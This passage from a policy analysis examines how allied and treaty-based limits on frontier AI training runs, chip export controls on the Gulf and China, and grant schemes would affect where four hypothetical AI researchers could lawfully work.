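If the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan all passed the same limit, some employers outside China and the Gulf might still be beyond its reach. Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India all have good relations with Washington, but the Biden administration left them off the list of 18 close allies in its control on model weights. None of the four was on the Dutch government's list of Paris Call signatories either.

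Their behaviour after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 offers a clue to which would follow an allied restriction:

| State | What a frontier researcher would find there | Response to the 2022 sanctions on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Research offices of several US laboratories, and a public supercomputer with over 10,000 advanced chips | Adopted the EU's sanctions within days |
| Israel | AI startups, and large research offices of US chip companies | Imposed no comparable sanctions |
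| Singapore | A Google DeepMind laboratory, and many Asian technology firms | Imposed narrower measures of its own |
| India | A large pool of engineers, and a government scheme that rents out about 38,000 AI chips cheaply | Imposed none |

On this evidence, Switzerland would probably follow its neighbours, and Singapore might adopt part of the limit. Israel and India seem less likely to adopt it. But sanctions are an imperfect guide, because an AI limit would affect different interests from the oil and weapons supplies India had to protect with Russia.

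If the US law covered foreign subsidiaries, moving to an American company's office in one of these countries would do little to help a researcher avoid it. The researcher would need a local employer, and few of those have enough computing power. Switzerland's public supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,750 advanced chips. If each performed as well as the H100 used in earlier examples, Alps would need about nine months to complete 10^26 operations, and no other project could use it during that time. India's chips add up to more on paper, but they are of mixed types and belong to many separate providers.

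Allies could keep it that way by limiting chip exports, but they would have to set the limits low. The Biden administration's rules would have capped most countries outside the list at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years, unless they got special approval. A single cluster of that many chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

The assumption is also wrong about the Gulf, parts of which might join the restriction. Bahrain signed the Paris Call on the first day. The Emirates and Qatar joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, in early 2026. Israel, Singapore and India also belong to it. A government in any region that wants American chips may accept an American limit on their use. Where researchers could lawfully go would therefore depend on which countries had signed. For now, though, the shortage of chips would rule out most neutral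 countries for the largest training runs.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects more broadly to limiting restrictions to allies. It argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a body with authority beyond any single coalition should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### A draft treaty with China

The most detailed plan for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence,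 defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it could be made safe, which might take decades.

The draft sorts training runs into three bands. At the earlier examples' rent of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, each band also has a price:

| Operations in the run | Approximate rent | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Under $14,000 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | $14,000 to $1.4 million | Approval and monitoring |
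| Above 10^24 | Over $1.4 million | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It would prohibit new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which the draft puts at about 4 × 10^24 operations. It would also prohibit new runs on the scale of Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions trained on Alps and released in 2025. Judging by its size and training data, Apertus took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations.

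Hardware rules would support these limits by barring anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years of continuous work to reach 10^24 operations, so secretly breaking the limit on one small cluster would be impractical. A startup founded by a few researchers could therefore no longer train competitive general models on rented chips, which a national limit of 10^26 would still allow.

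Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence services, and would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to confirm what the chips were being used for. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the US and China would each assume the other was hiding something.

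The restriction on research is the one that limits individuals most. It covers work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, even if nobody runs a large model, so Ruth could break it by working out ideas on a whiteboard. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would stay legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in medium-sized training runs, since a new algorithm there would suggest forbidden research. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to make such monitoring plausible.

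States that did not join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and then sanctions and visa bans if they pursued superintelligence. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against violations of arms-control agreements, which suggests that they have sabotage or military force in mind as a last resort. Their proposal also includes inducements to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They consider wide membership essential because if only the United States and China joined, the next-closest developer might overtake them within a couple of years.

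The treaty would need national laws to bind individuals, just as an allied restriction would. Those laws could be modeled on the ones required by the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which each member state must prohibit the banned conduct on its territory and extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world. The United States ratified that convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary criminal law until October 1998. If an AI treaty copied the nationality clause, Chinese law would have to apply to Jun in Zurich, as US law applied to Ruth abroad.

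### Objections to the treaty

The obvious problem is feasibility, and the draft concedes much of it. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect the political will to appear if leaders come to understand the risk, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that require little sacrifice. Washington has since taken one small step of this kind with Beijing, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised this in November, but a hotline is a much smaller concession than allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

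The United States would also lose its lead in AI under the agreement, as the draft admits, and verification could expose commercial and military secrets. The draft argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting both. This will not convince readers who put the chance far lower, or who think a halt would only move the work into secret government laboratories.

The plan has become weaker since November 2025. Scher and colleagues designed it around preventing training. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people run models, which they thought would require more invasive measures. Models already do part of that research, so a treaty that began in 2027 would probably need those extra controls, which the published design barely covers.

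Another concern is freedom of research. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing power cannot last unless research is restricted too. Steady gains in efficiency would erode the treaty's threshold, just as they would a national one. At the rate the draft cites, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A single discovery could make this happen sooner. The draft credits the transformer, the design behind current language models, with about two years' worth of progress by itself.

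The arithmetic is a good reason to think some restriction on research would be necessary, but it does not show that officials could decide fairly which research to restrict. Many methods that reduce the compute needed to train a model also make it more capable, and researchers use them in medicine and climate science. Under the draft, the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad" within AI, though the hope is that it would do little damage outside the field. In Germany, where the constitution protects freedom of research, a vague ban would be open to legal challenge. American researchers could rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

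Critics can also object that a system for tracking chips and researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it is less reassuring to a researcher in Shanghai whom the police accuse of working on a forbidden algorithm, and who may have no independent court to appeal to.

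### Where the four researchers could go

Suppose the United States and its main allies agree to ban training runs above 10^26 operations for two years. Each promises to apply the ban in its own territory and to its citizens and permanent residents everywhere. Congress passes its law first, and Britain passes its own 11 months later.

During those months London stays open to Owen, to Jun if he gets a visa, and to Kavita if she gives up her green card, but not to Ruth.

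Owen's position changes the most when the British law takes effect. Resigning from an American company no longer helps him, because the law bars him, as a British citizen, from doing the work even in Zurich or Abu Dhabi. Jun can still leave, since he isn't a citizen of any country in the group. He could return to Beijing, or work in Switzerland or Singapore if they had stayed out of the group and an employer there had the chips. Kavita would have to surrender her green card, but she could then go home to India, where she doesn't need a visa. India's absence from the group therefore matters as much to her as China's does to Jun. If the allies had banned the work only on their own soil, Ruth and Owen could also move to any country outside the group.

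All four could still join a startup in San Francisco or London that trained smaller models.

A global agreement on the draft's terms would rule out most of that work too. Suppose it also included the nationality clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that China, Britain and the United States had passed the necessary laws. Ruth, Jun and Owen could still lawfully work on specialised systems, on safety research that avoided the restricted topics, or on approved runs below 10^24 operations. Changing employer or country would not expand their legal options, although Jun would be safe from prosecution in Beijing if the Chinese authorities chose not to enforce their own law.

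Kavita's case would depend on India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If India rejected this treaty too, she could surrender her green card, move to Bengaluru and resume frontier research without breaking any law. Her new employer would be limited to the chips it already had, and she might not get a visa to visit the United States again.

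## Chinese and Gulf employers

If the United States and its allies adopt a slowdown and China does not, the main employers still free to do the restricted work will be in China and perhaps the Gulf. The United States has some legal leverage over both through the chips they use. It has much more over the Gulf, because laboratories there depend on American-designed chips, while China makes some of its own.

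### How US law follows a chip

An Nvidia chip bound for Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States. Nvidia designs it in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and another Taiwanese company may build it into a server. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under US export controls anyway. For advanced AI chips it asks, roughly, two questions:

1. Did the manufacturer use certain US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from it? Nearly every advanced chip plant contains American machines, so the answer is almost always yes.
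2. Is the chip powerful enough to be on the control list, and is it going to a country or company that the rule covers?

If both answers are yes, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, even if the seller, the buyer and the plant are all foreign. The bureau can attach conditions, such as who may use the chips and what the buyer must report. It can also change or revoke the licence without notice.

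In 2020 the bureau applied a version of the rule to chips that foreign plants made to the designs of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% the next year, although the sale of one of its phone businesses accounts for part of that. Despite the rule, analysts who took apart a Huawei AI processor in 2024 found a TSMC chip inside, which had apparently reached Huawei through another of TSMC's Chinese customers.

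Although the rule controls chips rather than people, a researcher can still violate it. The US export regulations forbid anyone from using a controlled item that they know was supplied in violation of the regulations. An engineer who knowingly ran a training job on smuggled chips could therefore commit a US offence, even if the job itself was legal in the country where it ran.

### The current Gulf terms

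The United States eased its export controls for the Emirates on 10 July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the change partly as recognition of military cooperation. The change also carries out an AI agreement that the two governments signed in May 2025, in which the Emirates promised to match their own construction with investment in American data centres.

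The change is narrower than its title suggests. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the user is on an approved list:

| User in the Emirates | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Not needed |
| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
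| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| Anyone else, including state-owned companies and recipients of government grants | Needed, unless the Commerce Department adds them to the list |

A state-backed laboratory therefore can't assume that it shares the government's exemption. G42 has its own, but will have to apply again if it has not become a US company by April. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

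G42 has already made significant concessions. It removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and by February 2026 it had agreed to build a system that lets American officials check who is using its clusters.

Saudi Arabia has less favourable terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The July upgrade did not extend to Saudi Arabia, which remains in a group of countries where the bureau enforces the licence requirement.

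*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced a further plan in October for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026). A researcher who joined Humain might find many of the chips reserved for an American company.

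### Making a slowdown a condition of supply

None of the published terms limits how large a model a Gulf company may train, and the chips already approved are enough to train one above the limits Congress has considered. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI count each of Nvidia's latest chips as about 2.5 H100s. On that basis, 35,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

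Washington could fairly easily limit the size of training runs at both companies. Humain needs approval for further chips, so the bureau could write a maximum training run into the next licence. G42 currently needs no licence, but its exemption runs out in April, which would be a natural time to impose a limit. A sale of G42 to American owners would give Congress another route. A slowdown law that covered foreign companies owned by Americans, as the Iran sanctions do, would then bind G42 directly, and researchers who moved there would be in the same legal position as those at a US firm's foreign office.

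Checking compliance with a training limit would take more than G42's present arrangements. G42 says it developed a compliance system for its chips under US guidelines, and the monitoring it agreed to in February shows American officials whether someone is using a cluster in breach of export rules. For a training limit, officials would also need to know what approved users are doing. They could watch for thousands of chips working on one job for weeks, but an operator might split a run between sites or describe it as several smaller ones.

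The threat behind such a condition is the loss of future chips. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working if the Emirates refused, but G42 would give up a great deal. TNW reports that the partnership permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. Huawei, the obvious alternative supplier, can't meet demand in China.

The United States also has something to lose from strict limits on Gulf laboratories. The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the American companies on the approved list want to build data centres in the Emirates. A president might decide that a military partner's goodwill matters more than strict limits. Gulf governments could also fairly ask why they should accept inspection of their training runs if American laboratories did not.

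Congress may tighten the terms anyway. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November amid a scandal, lawmakers pressed to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to report their location. That would help to find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't stop someone from training a forbidden model on chips in a known data centre.

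### What China can train on its own chips

A condition of supply does little to constrain a laboratory that uses Chinese chips. Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of how much such a laboratory can do. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined that with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

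Their central estimate is that the Horinger site has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. If Horinger used all its capacity for one job and its chips worked as efficiently as in the earlier examples, a run of 10^26 operations would take about five weeks, or between three and twelve weeks across the range. The same run would take two and a half days on Colossus 2.

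Chinese law, at least, would allow Jun to work in China on models that a US limit of 10^26 forbade. But he would have far fewer chances to learn from large experiments that go wrong, which teach frontier researchers a lot. A laboratory that can do only one big run every few months has to choose its experiments more carefully.

The shortage will probably last. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but that its advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's total computing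 power.

DeepSeek shows how far a strong laboratory can get with Huawei's chips. Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that on 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that these chips already handle heavy user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a plan to install at least 160,000 units of a newer Ascend chip at DeepSeek's own site.

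Running a finished model is easier than training one, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly without breaking down. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open how far that is from training frontier models entirely on Chinese hardware.

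A researcher who used Ascend chips might still be breaking US law. In May 2025 the bureau warned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been developed or produced in violation of its rules, so using them could be an offence. Horinger runs on the 910B and 910C. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law. The American threat means little to Jun in Inner Mongolia, but it might worry a foreign colleague who expected to travel.

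Washington has been allowing more chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. In November, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) relayed a report of new approvals.

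Chip sales to China could be large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that Chinese chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million Nvidia H200 chips before 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so three million would have 37 times Horinger's capacity. A government that limited American laboratories while approving sales on that scale would be equipping the employers most likely to hire the researchers whose work it had stopped.

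The bureau could put a training limit in those licences too, but Beijing is unlikely to admit the inspectors needed to check it. The bureau applies its chip rule to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate, but enforcement is hard even outside China because intermediaries can hide the real customer. Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reports that Washington was about to blacklist a Singapore firm whose controlling shareholder is alleged to be a Chinese spy.

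### Who has gone to China

Sheehan and Zhuang's study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers is the best evidence of how readily such people move. After six years, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had left for Chinese employers. Of those ten, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors. Because the sample is small, the true rate of departure to Chinese employers could easily have been anywhere from 5% to 18%.

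Many of the 87 had reasons to leave the United States. In those years Chinese researchers faced visa delays, pandemic travel bans and prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Most of the sample stayed anyway, which suggests that suspicion and inconvenience alone do not drive many people out.

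A slowdown would put a different kind of pressure on researchers. Between 2019 and 2025, those who wanted to train the most capable models had a strong professional reason to be in the United States. A limit on training would give them a professional reason to leave. The study includes many people whom a limit would hardly affect. Forty of those who stayed were professors, and few university projects come near the thresholds in the 2026 bills. The study's subjects were also already publishing at a leading conference in 2019, so many have probably since acquired green cards, mortgages and children at American schools. Jun is still on a work visa and has less to keep him in the country.

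For these reasons the study probably understates departures under a long slowdown, though nobody can say by how much.

Some prominent researchers have already moved to Chinese companies without a slowdown. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he worked on the Gemini models, before moving to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. Yao Shunyu, who had helped develop AI agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent and became its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Another researcher with the same name in English left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, partly because he objected to Anthropic's public statements about China. Even a researcher with a political grievance may prefer another American laboratory, as long as one is still doing frontier research.

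China's effort to build its own chipmaking machines shows that determined recruiting can help a country make progress on technology it isn't allowed to buy. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype of an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which is needed to make the most advanced chips. ASML has never been allowed to sell one to China. The prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

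According to Reuters, the recruiters looked for Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they knew its secrets and had fewer professional ties restraining them. Signing bonuses ranged from 3 million to 5 million yuan, about $420,000 to $700,000, and came with help buying a home. One recruit was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name, and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Some recruits who had taken another nationality got Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although Chinese law does not recognise dual nationality.

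False names would make a US-person rule harder to enforce, since prosecutors would first have to discover that an American had taken the job. The ASML case is a less certain guide to how fast AI knowledge would spread. That project took about six years and relied partly on components from older ASML machines. A training method doesn't require mirrors or lasers, so Jun's knowledge might help a Chinese laboratory within weeks if it had the chips to use it.

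### Why the move may be hard to reverse

Researchers who go to China may not be free to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some important staff.

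Moving a company abroad does not necessarily free its founders from Chinese travel restrictions. Manus, an AI startup founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, had moved its base to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred two of its founders from leaving China while officials reviewed the sale.

These reports concern a small number of prominent people, and nobody has published a figure for how many face such limits. China's exit and entry law gives officials broad power to stop citizens from leaving if they think the departure might harm national security or interests. Foreigners have somewhat more protection, but officials can stop them from leaving over a criminal case or, if a court so decides, an unresolved civil one.

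Jun might think harder before taking a job in Beijing if he suspected that he could not leave it when the American ban ended. But if he did go during a two-year ban, the United States could lose his work for much longer than two years.

### Paying people to stay

All the measures so far are prohibitions, but after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments tried paying weapons scientists instead. Tens of thousands of these scientists had lost most of their income, and some were open to offers. In late 1992 Russian police stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea with their families.

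The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid such scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes. The investor George Soros had already begun a separate programme for basic science, which gave more than 28,000 researchers $500 each, many months' salary for a Russian scientist.

For a 2005 article in *International Security*, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber analysed a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

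That is encouraging, but the survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and far fewer actually went. Grants also tended to go to scientists with good reputations and Western contacts, who may already have been less interested in going to North Korea. Ball and Gerber controlled for such differences statistically, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Ina Ganguli's 2017 study of the Soros grants provides better evidence of cause and effect. Eligibility depended on how many papers a scientist had published in leading journals, so she could compare otherwise similar scientists just above and just below the cutoff. Near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled the number of papers scientists published and made them more likely to remain in science, and the effects lasted for years. Her subjects were basic researchers in general, so the study shows that small grants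 can keep people in science, but it doesn't show that they keep weapons scientists from working for hostile employers.

Grants would have to be much larger today. A $500 grant changed a Russian physicist's life in 1993, but Jun may earn that in an hour or two. Paying 1,000 frontier researchers $2 million a year each would cost $2 billion annually. That is a lot for a grant programme but less than a third of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates Horinger cost to build. If the programme had to cover tens of thousands of people, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty suggests it might, it would cost at least ten times as much.

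The Soviet grants attracted scientists with money and with the chance to keep doing research, and the second attraction transfers better to AI. A frontier researcher who wants to keep building powerful systems might accept a well-equipped safety project, with thousands of chips and access to unreleased models, more readily than a larger salary for doing nothing. Such a project would not satisfy someone who only wanted to train the next and biggest model.

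Governments would also have to decide whom to pay. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that, in the projects it reviewed from a related Energy Department programme, more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Governments should find it easier to identify the right AI researchers, because laboratories know who has led their largest training runs. But paying only those most likely to leave would reward people for threatening to go, and colleagues who had complied without complaint would resent it.

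In 1992 Congress offered another inducement by letting up to 750 former Soviet scientists apply for permanent residence without a job offer. A similar offer today would put Jun in Kavita's position. His work would no longer depend on a sponsor or a deemed-export licence, but any rule that covers permanent residents abroad would cover him, and he would have permanent residence to lose if he left.

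### What is left for the four researchers

This scenario keeps the earlier allied ban on training runs above 10^26 operations, which also applies to citizens and permanent residents abroad. Washington now makes the same limit a condition of chip supplies to the Gulf. The Gulf states accept it, but China does not adopt the limit.

Ruth and Owen could not get around the ban by moving to Beijing or Abu Dhabi, because American law applies to her abroad and British law applies to him. If the allies had banned the work only on their own territory, both could go to Beijing, but the terms on which Abu Dhabi's laboratories get their chips would still rule out Abu Dhabi.

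Even if Kavita surrendered her green card, the Gulf could offer her only smaller projects. Since October 2025, China has offered a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require an employer's invitation, so she might get in if she met its conditions.

Jun can still go home, but he would have fewer chips there than he had in San Francisco and might have to hand over his passport. A research grant and a green card could make more difference to him than to the other three, but he would need both before he left.
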